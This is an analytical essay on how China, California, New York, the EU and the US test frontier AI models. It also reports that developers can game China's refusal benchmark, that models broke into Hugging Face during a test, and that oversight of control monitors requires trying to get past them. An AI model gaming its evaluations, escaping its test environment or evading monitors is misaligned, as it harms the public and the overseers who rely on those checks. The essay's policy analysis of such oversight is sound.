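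The two refusal tests catch opposite faults. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the questions it must refuse but fail badly on those it should answer, which include harmless questions about China's history, political system and ethnic groups. Western developers also measure unnecessary refusals, but neither the EU nor California limits them.

Under the 2024 document, the developer may do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the work itself, at least three people sign the report, including the company's legal representative. China's procedure is therefore mostly first-party testing that an official reviews before launch. This is much like the FDA's review of a medical device, except that the developer knows the pass mark in advance.

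### What a pass mark guarantees

A model passes the first refusal test if it wrongly answers no more than 15 of the 300 questions. If the questions are a fair sample of the forbidden questions that users will ask, the chance of passing depends on how often the model fails in use:

| Share of forbidden questions the model answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 7% | 10% |
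| 10% | 0.1% |

The test is good at stopping a model that fails 10% of the time, but 300 questions are too few to reliably judge a model close to the limit. An official who sees an honest pass can still conclude that the failure rate is very unlikely to be as high as 10%. The official could not infer a comparable figure from a European or Californian developer's statement that its testing was adequate.

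The guarantee applies to the total score, not to each risk. The 2024 document calls for at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks. If a bank of 500 questions had only 20 on one risk, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 when it should have refused, refuse the rest, and still pass with 96%. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, but it would need many more questions to be reliable.

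A bigger weakness is that the developer can prepare its model for the test, because it writes the questions itself. It can train the model on the whole question bank, or put the key words from every question into a filter. The model may then pass easily but fail when a user asks for the same thing in slang or as part of a story. A developer could also draw a new sample of questions whenever it doesn't like a result. A model with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

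The 2024 document recommends updating the question banks every month, which keeps the questions current but doesn't stop the developer from training on the new ones. A regulator could largely prevent this by keeping its own questions secret. It would have to replace them occasionally, since developers would learn something about them from each failed test.

The rules almost certainly make Chinese developers do more of this kind of testing, because they need the results to launch legally. How carefully they do it is uncertain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce, because developers in China compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

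There is little evidence that the rules lead companies to test for other dangers. The 2024 document advises developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no number of test questions or pass mark for any of these. The F grades that the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai for risk assessment may partly reflect secrecy, but they are also consistent with companies running only the tests they are required to pass.

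### Plans that developers write for themselves

California takes nearly the opposite approach. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to cover, among other topics, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether a model has reached them, uses outside assessors, and handles risks from its internal use of a model. The law doesn't say what the thresholds should be or how much testing is enough.

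A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report summarises the results of the risk assessment and any evaluations by third parties. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Each developer also uses criteria in its own framework to decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report.

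Suppose that in their frameworks, one company promises four weeks of testing by two outside teams before every release, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after one week of testing by one outside team, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to promise less. A company may remove a promise from its framework, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This limits the problem a little, because journalists and competitors can then point out that a promise has been removed.

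The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to change this calculation, since a few days' delay can cost a leading developer more than that. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more to developers, because a public lawsuit for lying about safety would worry customers and investors.

A good argument for letting developers write the plan is that they can change it as quickly as the models change. If lawmakers had fixed the tests in 2025, companies would now be spending time on tests that every new model passes. Writing its own plan also lets a company test for a danger that no official has thought of.

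This argument supports keeping the content of the tests flexible. It is a weaker reason to leave out the number of trials, because the number needed to show that a failure is rare doesn't change when a new model comes out. A law could require enough trials to support whatever failure rate the company claims, and let the company choose the trials.

California's lawmakers knew they had chosen a mild law. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach," much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits.

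So far the law has changed companies' documents more visibly than their testing. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, but five months after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute still gave xAI a D− for risk assessment. The law can make a company reveal that it tests little, but it leaves any response to others.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It is too early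 to know whether the act will change testing, but a company that already complies in California will probably see the main changes in how it reports incidents.

### The EU's moving standard

The EU also lets developers choose their tests, but it gives officials the power to examine the results. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. CSET described the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice and the clearest account yet of how the EU expected developers to test their most advanced models.

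A signatory must assess at least four risks for each such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then runs its evaluations, making a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

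The amount of testing depends mainly on what counts as the state of the art. In the chapter published by the European Commission (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard has the advantage of rising when one company invents a better test, but it can also stand still or fall. If all the leading companies gave outside testers one week, a company could argue that one week was the state of the art. The suggestion of 20 business days works against this, but it only indicates what is usually appropriate.

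The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without them if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions are reasonable, because repeating every outside test for a small update would be wasteful and a qualified evaluator may not be available. But qualified evaluators are so scarce that the second exemption could apply quite often, especially to companies that start looking late. To prevent late searches, the Code requires early efforts to find an evaluator.

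When evaluators are available, the Code requires that they get "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* criticises it for not specifying what this means in practice. The Code could therefore be satisfied whether an evaluator sees only the model's answers or examines its internals.

Companies must keep their records for at least ten years and report an incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public gets much less information than the AI Office, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

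*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explained that the AI Office could start enforcing the rules in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The office can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. These powers are stronger than those of any authority in California under SB 53, and they allow officials to repeat a developer's tests instead of reading about them. Four months is too short to judge how officials will use these powers.

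Some indirect evidence suggests that the Code has already widened testing. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for manipulation, one of the Code's four risks, as well as for the dangers covered by its own long-standing policy, though it might have tested for manipulation anyway. The Code also allows a company to release a model after an inconclusive result, as Anthropic did, if the company can justify the decision under its own criteria.

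The evidence on testing time is less encouraging, because few outside testers have had the 20 business days that the Code suggests.

### Government testers who need an invitation

No US federal law requires developers to test advanced models, but the government has testing agreements with some developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements cover tests before and after release, which CAISI can carry out in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed.

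By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. This is the clearest case of an arrangement adding tests, since government experts ran them and can use secret information about weapons that a company's own staff don't have. It is unclear how much they added, because the announcement doesn't specify how many of the evaluations took place before release, how long they lasted or whether any company changed a model because of them.

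A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals only with models' abilities in cybersecurity. It directed security agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold. Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get access next.

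The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 30-day window for the government to examine a model. The order's wording is "up to 30 days", so a developer that offered three days would also comply. The full 30 days is about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's suggestion. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public release may come later. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

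Developers can't easily train a model to pass a secret benchmark, which is one clear advantage over China's question banks. But they may learn little from it. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that agencies will share results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding, and that a developer has little chance to challenge the classification of its model. A company that hears only that its model is dangerous will have trouble knowing what to fix.

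*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework for these reviews by the deadline of 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The day before, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations had asked the president to release the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and the procedure, and that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source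 developers at a disadvantage.

Their distinction is sensible. The government has to keep the questions secret or the benchmark loses its value, but it could publish the number of tests, how long they take and which abilities they measure without helping anyone cheat. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the review is thorough or a formality.

Developers may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. In the same month as the order, government restrictions led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies that saw this happen have good reason to show the government their next models early, even if no law requires it.

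### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on outside auditors as well as the companies themselves. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control in the two-page text:

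- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies agreed dates with the president's AI task force in early December. Each has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

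A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has looked at anything. The auditor's job is to check the company's controls, which doesn't necessarily involve testing the model. An auditor might confirm that a monitoring program is running and that somebody reads its alerts. To find out whether the program catches a misbehaving model, somebody has to try to get past it, as METR did at Anthropic. Under the accord, the company and its auditor decide whether to do that.

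Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. No outside body repeats the auditor's work, and the report goes to the board. Bad news is better sent to an independent committee than to the manager in charge of the launch, but the committee's members still have a duty to the company's shareholders. The accord would be much stronger if it gave CAISI the right to see the reports and repeat some of the checks.

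The agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, though its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. It has not yet led to a published audit, but it may well lead to more outside checks in 2027, since the companies probably would not all have promised to hire auditors by the same day without it.

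### A lawsuit as a substitute for a rule

California has also tried to influence testing through the courts. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

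A court can find a company negligent for inadequate testing even if no one specified in advance which tests it should run. In an ordinary negligence case, the court considers, after the harm has occurred, which dangers a reasonably careful company would have foreseen and what it would have done about them. The answer can depend on what other companies do. If most developers attack their own test environments before running a dangerous model in them, a company that didn't will have trouble explaining why. Published frameworks, the EU Code and system cards could all be evidence of normal practice, even where they aren't legally binding.

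Liability can also cover accidents that happen before release, which launch rules miss. China's assessment begins when a company wants to offer a service to the public, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A company that may have to pay for such an accident has a reason to check the safety of its internal tests as carefully as that of its products.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows beforehand how much testing a court will consider enough. A cautious company may test more than necessary, while a reckless one may assume that it won't be caught or that it can settle. Test records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If engineers record a weakness in a sandbox and the company uses it anyway, a lawyer can later show that the danger was foreseeable. Some companies may therefore look less hard for weaknesses, particularly when a launch is near. That is risky,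 because a court can also treat a failure to look as carelessness.

California's suit is too recent to have visibly affected testing. OpenAI paused training and sped up its alerts before the state sued.
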